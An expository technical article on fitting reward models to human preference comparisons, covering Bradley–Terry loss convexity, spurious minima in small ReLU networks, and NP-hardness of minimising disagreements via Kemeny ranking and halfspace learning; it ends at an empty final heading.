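# Local optima and computational hardness when fitting non-convex reward models to preference data

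## How a reward is fitted to comparisons, and where convexity is lost

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options people prefer. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of replies to a prompt, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly. The model's scores replace human judgments in this last step, so errors in the fit carry over to what the chatbot learns.

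To fit a reward model, the developer picks a reward class (the set of functions under consideration) and a loss (a number measuring how badly a function matches the recorded choices). A program then adjusts the function's parameters until the loss stops falling, usually by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the reward class consists of linear functions, this search ends at the best function in the class. If it consists of neural networks, even very small ones, the search can end at a function that is worse than others in the class, and the developer cannot tell this from the final loss.

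### From preference pairs to the Bradley–Terry loss

The data are preference pairs: two options, one of which a judge chose and the other of which the judge rejected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard loss from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

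$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The fit looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and for one comparison the negative logarithm works out as

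$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed choice. A comparison between two options with equal rewards adds 0.693 to the loss. If the chosen option's reward is higher by 2.197, its predicted probability is 90% and the comparison adds 0.105. If the rejected option's reward is higher by the same amount, the comparison adds 2.303.

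In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the formula's assumptions about people: each reply has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two replies follows a logistic distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian instead, the same reasoning leads to Thurstone's 1927 model.

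Comparisons usually come from several judges who disagree, so *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats reward fitting as a kind of election in which each participant is a voter. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), the voters are written principles, such as a preference for the more helpful or the less toxic reply. Both papers fit a single function, the aggregate reward, to all the voters' comparisons, and the total loss is the sum of each voter's losses.

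An aggregate reward should at least be Pareto optimal, meaning that if every voter prefers one option to another, the preferred option receives the higher reward. The loss has no term that enforces this, so whether the best-fitting reward is Pareto optimal is a separate question from whether training finds that reward.

### Convexity in the reward values

If each option can have any reward, independently of the others, the unknowns are the numbers $r_1,\dots,r_m$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in them. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function $\log(1+e^t)$ is convex because its slope increases with $t$, from 0 to 1. Each term of the loss is this function with $t$ equal to a difference of two rewards, so each term is convex in the rewards. The loss is a sum of these terms, and a sum of convex functions is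 convex. This holds for any set of votes, including votes that contradict each other or form a cycle.

A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest loss of any setting in the class. A local minimum is a setting whose loss no small change can reduce, and a local minimum that is not global is usually called *spurious*. A stationary point is a setting at which the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, and so is every local minimum, so one can tell whether the search has succeeded by checking whether the gradient is zero. If the loss is not convex, a point with zero gradient could also be a spurious minimum, a saddle or a maximum.

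A convex loss may have no minimum. If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$ and no other comparison counteracts that preference, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, but never reaches its limit. Ge and colleagues therefore accept any ranking whose parameters can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum. Disagreement removes the problem on the disputed pairs because, as Hollender and Kraiczy observe, the data then contain comparisons in both directions, and a large gap increases the loss on one of them.

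Optimisation is therefore easy when the reward values are free, but free values are nearly useless for scoring chatbot replies. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the same model. In a public arena where people compare chatbots, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is ample for estimating one number per chatbot. In reward modelling, each reply typically appears in just one comparison, so there are about half as many comparisons as replies. A separate number for each reply also gives no way to score a new one. The reward therefore has to be a function of the reply's features, and the unknowns become the parameters of that function.

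### Linear and polynomial rewards stay convex

The simplest approach uses a frozen embedding, a vector of features for each option that stays fixed while the reward is fitted. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take these features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed and define the reward as a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(x)=\langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$. The difference between two rewards is then $\langle\theta,\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rangle$, which is linear in the weights $\theta$. Since the loss is convex in this difference, it is also convex in $\theta$. Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors.

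Holding the features fixed is also a simplification of what laboratories do. Zhu and colleagues note that in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, the features could change during reward training. Lambert describes the default design as a full language model with a small linear output on top. When the features are trained along with the output weights, the reward differences are no longer linear in the unknown parameters.

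Linearity in the parameters does not require linearity in the option. A quadratic reward on two features,

$$s_1x+s_2y+s_3x^2+s_4xy+s_5y^2,$$

is curved as a function of $x$ and $y$ but linear in the coefficients $s_1,\dots,s_5$, and the coefficients are what the fit has to find. The loss is therefore convex for polynomials of any fixed degree. Hollender and Kraiczy use this in a proof about polynomial rewards. They first consider only coefficients inside a bounded box, show that the best ones lie strictly inside it, and conclude from convexity that nothing outside the box does better. Their companion theorem on neural networks has no such last step, and it holds for networks whose parameters stay within a finite range.

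The drawback of polynomials is that they need many coefficients. Over an embedding with 4,096 features, a general polynomial of degree two has about 8.4 million, and one of degree three has about 11.5 billion. Small networks can represent functions that curve in many directions with far fewer parameters, which is one reason to use a network instead.

### The small network

The network in question is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer:

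$$f(x)=\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\max(0,\;a_i\cdot x+\eta_i).$$

Each of the $k$ terms is a hidden unit, and $k$ is the width. A unit sums the features with weights $a_i$, adds an offset $\eta_i$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output weights $\alpha_i$ then combine the units' outputs. The constant $\beta$ cancels in every comparison, so it does not affect the fit.

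Sun and colleagues describe MLPs as a common choice for turning embeddings into scores. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, such a model's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the trained network's loss is within a certain distance of the global minimum, and this distance shrinks as the data grow. They write that it is "unrealistic to assume" that training reaches the global minimum itself.

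Three features of the formula break convexity: units switch on and off as their weights change, output weights multiply input weights, and the units are interchangeable. Their effects differ considerably, and a dataset with three options is enough to show the differences.

### Three options and one unit

Let each option have a single feature, with the options at $-1$, $0$ and $+1$. Of the voters, 90% prefer $+1$ to $0$, and 70% prefer $-1$ to $0$. Nobody compares $+1$ with $-1$. Each of the two pairs contributes its average loss. Since only differences count, set the reward of option $0$ to zero and write $p$ for the reward of $+1$ and $q$ for the reward of $-1$. The loss is

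$$L(p,q)=0.9\ln(1+e^{-p})+0.1\ln(1+e^{p})+0.7\ln(1+e^{-q})+0.3\ln(1+e^{q}).$$

With unrestricted rewards, the predicted probability for each pair can match its vote share exactly. The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero when the predicted probability equals 0.9, which gives $p=\ln 9=2.197$, and the same calculation gives $q=\ln(7/3)=0.847$. The loss is then 0.936. This is the entropy floor, the lowest Bradley–Terry loss any rewards could reach given how the votes split on each pair. It is above zero because no reward can fit both sides of a split vote.

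A linear reward $wx$ forces $q=-p$, so it cannot put both outer options above the middle one. Its lowest loss, at $w=\ln 1.5=0.405$, is 1.346, barely better than the 1.386 from giving every option the same reward.

A single hidden unit with its output weight fixed at 1 and no offset gives the reward $\max(0,wx)$. If $w$ is positive, the unit is on for option $+1$ and off for $-1$, so $p=w$ and $q=0$. The second pair contributes a constant 0.693 to the loss, and the first pair is fitted perfectly at $w=2.197$, where the total loss is $0.325+0.693=1.018$. If $w$ is negative, $p=0$ and $q=-w$. The first pair now contributes the constant 0.693, and the best weight is $w=-0.847$, where the total loss is $0.693+0.611=1.304$.

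The weight $w=0$ lies between these two settings. All rewards are equal there, and the loss is 1.386. The loss has slope $0.2$ just to the left of zero and $-0.4$ just to the right, so $w=0$ is a local maximum. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $2.197$ from any positive starting weight and at $-0.847$ from any negative one. The weight $-0.847$ is a spurious local minimum because the gradient there is zero and every nearby weight has a higher loss, but $2.197$ has a lower loss.

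| Reward | Reward of −1 | Reward of 0 | Reward of +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.847 | 0 | 2.197 | 0.936 |
| One unit, w = 2.197 | 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.018 |
| One unit, w = −0.847 | 0.847 | 0 | 0 | 1.304 |
| Best linear, w = 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | 1.346 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |

Even the inferior network minimum has a lower loss than the best linear reward, so a developer who chose between the two models by loss would keep the network and would not learn from the comparison that it had missed its own optimum. The unrestricted fit implies that about 79% of voters would choose $+1$ over $-1$ if asked, and the linear reward also ranks $+1$ highest. The inferior network minimum, however, ranks $-1$ highest and predicts that only 30% would choose $+1$ over it, so a chatbot trained on that reward would aim for the wrong option.

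The example still works when less of the network is fixed in advance. Even with a free offset and a free output weight, a single ReLU unit with one input can only rise or only fall along the line, so it cannot put both $-1$ and $+1$ above $0$. At best, it still fits one pair and leaves the other tied, and both minima remain with the same losses.

A single comparison can make the loss non-convex. When a voter prefers $+1$ to $0$, the loss as a function of the weight is $\ln(1+e^{-\max(0,w)})$. It is flat for negative $w$, because the unit is off, and starts to fall at $w=0$, where the unit switches on. The slope of a convex function never decreases, but here it drops from zero to a negative value. The opposite vote gives $\ln(1+e^{\max(0,w)})$, which is convex. So when the output weight is positive, convexity fails on comparisons where an active unit should raise the reward of the chosen option.

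### The L-shaped set

The same example is clearer if we ignore the weight $w$ and look only at the pairs $(p,q)$ that each reward class can produce. Unrestricted rewards produce every point of the plane. Linear rewards produce the line $q=-p$. The single unit produces the points $(w,0)$ with $w\ge 0$ and the points $(0,-w)$ with $w\le 0$. These two half-lines form an L with its corner at the origin.

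The loss over the plane is the same convex bowl in all three cases, with its lowest point at $(2.197,\,0.847)$, but the fit searches a different set in each. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The plane and the line are both convex, and a convex bowl over a convex set has no spurious minima. The L is not convex. Each arm has its own lowest point, and any path between them within the L has to climb through the corner.

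The segment that the L leaves out contains better solutions. Averaging the rewards at the two network minima gives the pair $(1.099,\,0.424)$, with a loss of 1.028. This is well below the inferior minimum's loss of 1.304 and almost as low as the better minimum's, but one unit cannot produce the average. At the inferior minimum, the loss would fall steeply if $p$ increased, but no small change in $w$ increases $p$.

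Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that this is true in general. For networks of any fixed size with at least one hidden layer, the set of functions they can compute is not convex unless the activation function is a polynomial. The ReLU and other common activation functions are not polynomials. The proof starts from the fact that the set contains every multiple of each of its members, so the segment from the zero function to any member stays inside the set. If the set were convex, the same would be true of the segments from every other member. But the number of linearly independent functions with this property is at most the number of parameters, whereas shifting the inputs of a network produces infinitely many linearly independent members.

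Although nobody needs the exact optimum, adding some tolerance to the set does not make it convex. Petersen and colleagues show that, for the ReLU and several other activation functions, averages of networks can still fall outside the set even after adding every function within some fixed distance of it. The L shows why. The points $(t,0)$ and $(0,t)$ lie on its two arms, and their midpoint is at distance $t/2$ from the nearest point of the L. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, this distance can exceed any fixed tolerance.

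Their theorem concerns functions on a whole region of feature space, whereas a dataset contains only finitely many options. On the three options above, two units with output weight 1 are enough to produce every pair in which $p$ and $q$ are both non-negative. That set is convex and contains the optimum, but a run that starts with both weights positive ends at a loss of 1.018, because both units then respond only to option $+1$. Whether training reaches the optimum therefore depends on how parameters map to functions as well as on the shape of the attainable set.

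### Products and interchangeable units

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, separate the two parts by writing the loss as a composition in which the parameters determine a function and the function determines the loss. The second step is almost always convex. A stationary point can then arise because the set of functions is not convex, or because the map from parameters to functions is degenerate at that setting. They call the first kind pure and the second spurious, which differs from the usual meaning of "spurious" given above. In their terms, the inferior minimum at $w=-0.847$ is pure because it comes from the L, and parameterising the same functions differently would not remove it.

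Multiplying weights together can make the loss non-convex even when the attainable set is convex. The linear reward from the example can be written as $abx$, with an input weight $a$, an output weight $b$ and no ReLU between them. This still represents exactly the linear functions, so the attainable set is still a straight line. But the loss is not convex in $(a,b)$, because $(1,\,0.405)$ and $(-1,\,-0.405)$ both give the optimal loss of 1.346, while their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives 1.386. The midpoint is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls if $a$ and $b$ move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. This saddle is an artefact of the parameterisation, since $(1,0)$ also represents the zero function but has a nonzero gradient.

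A saddle point can slow a search, but a small perturbation is enough to escape it. Trager and colleagues show that networks without activation functions have no spurious local minima, in the usual sense, for any smooth convex loss, provided the network can express every linear map from its inputs to its outputs. A reward has a single output, so such a network always meets this condition, however narrow its layers are. Multiplying weights together, without activation functions, therefore makes the loss non-convex but creates no spurious local minima.

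Interchangeable units also guarantee non-convexity. Swapping the two hidden units in a network leaves its function unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has a swapped copy that is equally good. In the two-unit version of the example, the weights $(2.197,\,-0.847)$ and $(-0.847,\,2.197)$ both reach the entropy floor of 0.936. Halfway between them, both weights equal 0.675, so the units are identical, neither responds to option $-1$, and the loss is 1.059. A network with $k$ distinct units has $k!$ such copies of every solution, or about 3.6 million for a width of ten. The copies are harmless in themselves because a search needs to find only one, but they give the loss surface many separate valleys of equal depth.

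### Non-convex does not mean hard

The one-unit problem has a spurious minimum but is trivial to solve. One can fit the weight once among the positive values and once among the negative ones, then keep the better result. This works because the activation pattern, the record of which hidden units are switched on for which data points, depends only on the weight's sign, and the loss is convex within each pattern. A similar enumeration is possible in principle for larger networks, but the number of patterns grows with the number of options, features and units, and the reward within each pattern again contains products of weights, so the loss there may not be convex.

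Complexity theory can help determine whether a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on all inputs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so a particular dataset of preferences may be easy. To prove that finding the best reward is NP-hard, one has to show how to translate every instance of some known hard problem into a set of comparisons, so that anyone who could find the best reward quickly could also solve the hard problem quickly. A drawing of a surface with two valleys does not provide such a translation,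 so it does not prove NP-hardness.

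## Complexity proofs for unrestricted and linear rewards

Fitting a linear reward becomes NP-hard if the developer changes only the objective, from the Bradley–Terry loss to the disagreement count, which is the number of observed comparisons that the reward ranks the wrong way round. This count is a natural objective because developers commonly report a reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Ties must count as disagreements, because otherwise a reward that gave every option the same value would have a perfect score.

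Both objectives depend on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and the rejected option. The Bradley–Terry term for a comparison falls smoothly as the gap grows. In the disagreement count, the comparison adds 1 until the gap becomes positive and 0 after that. This step is not convex, and its slope is zero on both sides, so it gives gradient descent no direction. These properties alone do not make the problem hard, but known hard problems can be translated into minimizing the disagreement count.

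### Five voters and three options

The two objectives can have different optimal rewards on the same data. Suppose three voters rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$, and two rank $b$ above $c$ above $a$. In the resulting 15 comparisons, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by three votes to two, and $b$ beats $c$ by five to none. The ranking $a,b,c$ disagrees with four comparisons, the fewest possible.

With unrestricted rewards and the reward of $c$ set to zero, the Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum of 8.394 when $a$ has reward 1.241 and $b$ has 1.546. These rewards rank $b$ first and disagree with five comparisons. If $a$ is ranked at least as high as $b$, the loss is at least 8.470.

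Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recall that at the minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. This explains the difference, because when every pair has the same number of comparisons, options with more wins then get higher rewards. Here $b$ has seven wins and $a$ has six, because $b$'s unanimous victory over $c$ adds more wins than $a$'s narrow one. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this is the ranking given by the Borda count, an old voting rule. Computing it takes little more than adding up wins, whereas finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard.

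### When the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum

For unrestricted rewards, Ford found the exact condition for a finite minimum in 1957. As Butler and Whelan state it, there must be no way to divide the options into two groups so that the first group's option won every comparison between the groups. If such a division exists, raising all the rewards in the first group by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons within either group, and raising them further always lowers the loss, just as widening the gap on a single undisputed pair does.

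The condition can also be stated using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A finite minimum exists and is unique if and only if every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the theorem in this form, with a constraint on the rewards (for example, that they sum to zero) because adding the same constant to all of them would otherwise give another minimum. The five voters above satisfy the condition. Nobody prefers $c$ to $b$, but $c$ has wins over $a$, and $a$ has wins over $b$, so the arrows lead from $c$ to $b$ and the gap between their rewards stays finite.

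It is not enough for the comparisons to connect all the options, because it also matters which option won each comparison. If the comparisons do not connect all the options, the problem is worse. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data of the same kind can then settle the order of two options in unconnected groups. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition: the comparisons connect all the options, and within every compared pair each option has won at least once.

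Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Butler and Whelan take from work on logistic regression:

- *Complete separation*: some reward ranks every comparison correctly. Multiplying that reward by a larger and larger number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but never to zero.
- *Quasi-complete separation*: no reward ranks every comparison correctly, but some reward ranks at least one correctly and ties the rest. The loss approaches a positive limit, and some predicted probabilities approach 1.
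- *Overlap*: neither of these holds, and the loss has a finite minimum.

A program can determine which case applies by computing which options can reach which others along the arrows. This takes at most on the order of $t^3$ steps for $t$ options. Butler and Whelan recommend doing it before the fit, because when an iterative fitting program runs out of steps, the usual reason is that some of the best-fitting rewards are infinite.

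Chatbot data in which each reply appears in only one comparison are an extreme case. If each reply has its own free reward, every pair forms its own group, the data are completely separated, and the comparisons do not determine the order of replies from different pairs.

Linear rewards share features across comparisons, which changes the condition. Write $z_k$ for the feature vector of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one in comparison $k$, so that the loss is

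$$\sum_k \log\left(1+e^{-\langle\theta,z_k\rangle}\right).$$

If there is a direction $v$ for which $\langle v,z_k\rangle$ is never negative and is positive for at least one $k$, then moving $\theta$ along $v$ keeps lowering the loss, so no minimum exists. If there is no such direction, the loss has a minimum, which is unique if the vectors $z_k$ span the feature space. If they don't span it, $\theta$ can move in a direction that affects none of the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a case in which the loss has a unique minimum because voters disagree on a set of comparisons whose directions span the space.

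The same conditions apply to polynomials of fixed degree, with powers and products of the features as additional features. However, the extra coefficients make separation more likely. If the vectors $z_k$ are linearly independent, the values $\langle\theta,z_k\rangle$ can be chosen freely, so some $\theta$ orders every compared pair correctly. The general quadratic over 4,096 features has 8.4 million coefficients, so a dataset of a million comparisons between distinct replies will usually leave the loss without a minimum. Adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of $\theta$ restores a unique minimum but changes the problem slightly.

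In all of these cases, standard convex optimization methods bring the loss within any chosen tolerance of its infimum in time polynomial in the size of the data and the number of digits of accuracy. For a fixed degree, the number of polynomial coefficients is polynomial in the number of features.

Non-uniqueness can still cause problems when training the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using a reward defined by the chatbot's probabilities. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that DPO's loss can have several minimisers, only one of which relates to the true reward in the way DPO's justification requires.

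### A linear program for perfect agreement

Before minimising disagreements, one can ask whether any linear reward has none at all. This is easy. Ge and colleagues write one inequality for each comparison in which $a$ won against $b$:

$$\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle\;\ge\;\langle\theta,\phi(b)\rangle+1.$$

Finding a $\theta$ that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, or establishing that there is none, is a linear programming problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. If some $\theta$ gives every winner a strictly higher reward than its loser, multiplying $\theta$ by a large enough number makes every gap at least 1, so the program with a margin of 1 also tests for complete separation.

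The options are again at $-1$, $0$ and $+1$, with one vote for each outer option over the middle one. No linear reward $wx$ satisfies both inequalities, but the reward $x^2$ does if $x^2$ is available as a second feature.

When the program has no solution, solving it does not tell us how many comparisons must be discarded to make it solvable. If that number is small and fixed, we can try every set of that size. With 1,000 comparisons, discarding two means solving 499,500 programs, and discarding ten means solving about $2.6\times10^{23}$. NP-hardness implies that no method avoids this kind of growth on all datasets, unless P = NP.

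### Fewest disagreements over all rankings

With unrestricted rewards, the disagreement count depends only on the order of the rewards, so the search is over rankings. Choosing the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters is Kemeny's rule, which dates from 1959.

For comparison data, the hardness proof uses the same arrows from winners to losers, with the options placed in a row from highest reward to lowest. Each disagreement is then an arrow pointing backwards, so minimising disagreements means finding the smallest set of arrows whose reversal would leave the graph without cycles. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. Any directed graph can serve as a dataset, with one option for each node and one comparison for each arrow, so a fast way to minimise disagreements would solve every instance of feedback arc set.

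Voting theorists have a harder task because their input consists of complete rankings, one per voter. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes how Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick handled this in 1989, using a theorem that voters can produce any pattern of majorities. Two voters are enough for each arrow from $a$ to $b$. One ranks $a$, then $b$, then the other options in some order. The second ranks those options in reverse order, then $a$, then $b$. The two voters agree that $a$ is better than $b$ and cancel out on every other pair.

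This construction needs many voters, while a set of written principles may contain only three or four. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four voters and with any larger even number. The problem is easy with two voters, because every ranking disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair where they differ, so either voter's own ranking is optimal.

Odd numbers of voters took much longer, because no pair of options can be tied, so every pair has an arrow and the graph is a tournament. Alon proved in 2006 that feedback arc set is NP-hard on tournaments, and in 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce hard tournaments. In July 2026 Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard for three voters, and Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Adding two voters with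 exactly opposite rankings changes no majority, so the problem is also NP-hard for five voters. Kemeny's rule is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards.

Peters reduces from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each node becomes six blocks of options whose majorities form cycles. Two orders of the blocks have equally few disagreements and represent the two sides of the cut. Each edge becomes two further options, which together add fewer disagreements when the edge's endpoints are on different sides. The lowest possible disagreement count therefore determines the size of the largest cut. Peters credits an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, with discovering the reduction, and reports that he and Claude models formalised its proof of correctness in Lean, a language for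 machine-checked mathematics.

The problem's difficulty depends more on how evenly the voters split than on how many there are. Madarasi shows that the problem is easy if more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair, and that otherwise it can be hard. To see why the first case is easy, suppose more than two-thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, more than two-thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and more than two-thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. Fewer than a third of the voters disagree with each of these preferences, so at least one voter must hold all three, which no ranking allows. The majorities therefore contain no cycle, and listing the options in majority order gives the best ranking. With three voters, a majority of more than two-thirds must be unanimous, and in Madarasi's hard instances the voters split two to one on every pair.

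Checking a proposed answer is also hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, prove that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. A better ranking quickly proves that the given one is not optimal, but no polynomial-time test can confirm optimality on all inputs unless P = NP. Madarasi extends the result to three voters. For the Bradley–Terry loss on the same votes, the developer only has to check whether the gradient is zero.

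### Fewest disagreements over linear rewards

A linear reward agrees with comparison $k$ exactly when $\langle\theta,z_k\rangle$ is positive. The length of $z_k$ does not affect the sign, so one can scale all the difference vectors to lie on a sphere around the origin. The reward with the fewest disagreements corresponds to the hemisphere that contains the most points. Johnson and Preparata proved in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978) that a discretised version of this problem is NP-complete when the number of points and the dimension can both grow.

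To turn this into a result about rewards, we need to show that every set of points can arise from comparisons. We can do this by adding an option whose features are all zero. Any linear reward function assigns this option zero. If a voter prefers an option with features $z$ to the zero option, the difference vector is $z$, and a reward function agrees with the vote exactly when $\langle\theta,z\rangle>0$. If the voter prefers the zero option, the reward function agrees exactly when $\langle\theta,z\rangle<0$.

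This also covers classifying points with a halfspace, a basic problem in machine learning. A halfspace classifier puts a point in the positive class if a weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds some threshold. Each positive example $z$ becomes a vote for $z$ over the origin, and each negative example becomes a vote for the origin over $z$. The threshold needs one more feature, equal to 1 for every $z$ and 0 for the origin, whose weight is the negative of the threshold. The reward's disagreements with the votes are then exactly the classifier's errors. Every hardness result about finding the best halfspace for a labelled dataset therefore applies to linear rewards.

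The two objectives can differ widely even with a single feature. Suppose that the chosen option exceeds the rejected one by 1 on this feature in 99 comparisons and falls short by 1,000 in one other. A positive weight agrees with 99 of the 100 comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of $(1000-99)/2=450.5$ at weight zero, so it decreases as the weight becomes negative, and it reaches its minimum at about $-0.003$. This weight agrees with only one of the 100 comparisons. Reversing its sign fixes this example, but no such quick fix works in general.

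### How close an approximation can come

Accepting slightly more disagreements than the minimum can make the problem easier, depending on the setting. For tournament rankings, Peters lists a positive result from *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007), which gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed tolerance, such as 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a ranking whose number of disagreements exceeds the minimum by at most that proportion. The running time can grow steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

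The scheme requires information on every pair of options, which complete rankings supply. It does not apply to chatbot data, where almost all pairs of replies have not been compared. The ranking it produces is also unrestricted, so there may be no linear reward that gives the options this order.

For linear rewards the problem is much harder. Getting half of the comparisons right is easy, because for any $\theta$ that produces no ties, either $\theta$ or $-\theta$ agrees with at least half. Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, review the series of proofs that doing better is NP-hard. Early proofs showed only that it is NP-hard to come within a small constant factor of the best accuracy, such as 262/261 in 1998 and 85/84 in 2006. Feldman and colleagues, and independently Guruswami and Raghavendra, then proved that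 even when some halfspace classifies 99% of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that classifies 51% correctly. The same is true for any other pair of fixed percentages below 100 and above 50.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues extend this to polynomials. For any fixed degree, it is NP-hard to distinguish datasets on which some halfspace correctly classifies 99% of the examples from datasets on which no polynomial of that degree correctly classifies more than 51%. The result carries over to rewards when each example is compared with the origin, because the difference between a polynomial's values at the two options is a polynomial in $z$ of at most the same degree. Replacing linear rewards with quadratic or cubic ones therefore does not avoid the hardness.

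These theorems also apply to Bradley–Terry fitting, because it runs in polynomial time. If the fitted reward always agreed with more than 51% of the comparisons whenever some linear reward agreed with 99%, one could use it to tell the two kinds of dataset apart. So unless P = NP, there are datasets where some linear reward agrees with 99% of the comparisons but the Bradley–Terry fit agrees with at most 51%. The same is true of any other loss that can be minimised in polynomial time.

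The errors in such datasets are placed in the worst possible way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that halfspaces can be learned despite some kinds of noise. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability, efficient algorithms approach the best possible accuracy. For some well-behaved distributions of points, they can do so even when an adversary chooses the errors. Preference data may be similarly benign. If judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and their true reward is linear, that reward ranks the more probable winner higher on every pair, so it minimises both the expected number of disagreements and the expected loss. The convex fit approaches this reward as the data grow. The conflict between the two objectives matters when judges depart systematically from the model, for example because groups of voters want different things.

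The NP-hardness also depends on requiring the algorithm to output a linear reward or a polynomial of fixed degree. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness result covers algorithms that may output any classifier. For these, theorists have to rely on stronger assumptions, such as that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute.

### Why a small number of features helps

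In the proofs for linear rewards, the number of features can grow with the data. If that number is fixed, a linear reward can produce few enough rankings for a computer to try them all.

With two features, a linear reward is a direction $\theta$ in the plane, and it ranks the options by how far they lie in that direction. As $\theta$ turns through a full circle, the order of two options changes only when $\theta$ is perpendicular to the line between them, which happens twice per turn. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are at most 90 changes and at most 90 strict rankings, out of $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ possible orderings. To minimise disagreements, one sorts the changes by angle, turns $\theta$ once around the circle, and updates the number of disagreements at each change.

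With more features, each pair of options defines a hyperplane through the origin that separates the weights favouring one from the weights favouring the other. These hyperplanes cut the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in a region produce the same ranking. Ge and colleagues use this to bound the number of linear rankings of $m$ options in $d$ dimensions by $m^{O(d)}$, where the exponent is at most proportional to $d$. They also cite Cover's exact formula from 1967 for options in general position. For ten options, it gives 1,742 rankings with three features and 18,990 with four. With nine features, all 3,628,800 rankings are possible.

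Johnson and Preparata's algorithm for the densest hemisphere takes on the order of $n^{d-1}\log n$ steps for $n$ points in a fixed dimension $d$. It is fast for a million comparisons with two features, but impractical for an embedding with 4,096 features, where the exponent is 4,095.

The restriction has to apply to the reward, not just to the voters' preferences. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports a result by Escoffier and colleagues on voters who rank options by distance from an ideal point. Even if all the options and ideal points lie in a plane, finding the best ranking remains NP-hard when the output may be any ranking. Linear rewards can produce every ranking if each of $m$ options has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, so Kemeny's rule is a special case of minimising disagreements over linear rewards.

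### A ranking rule that needs only linear programs

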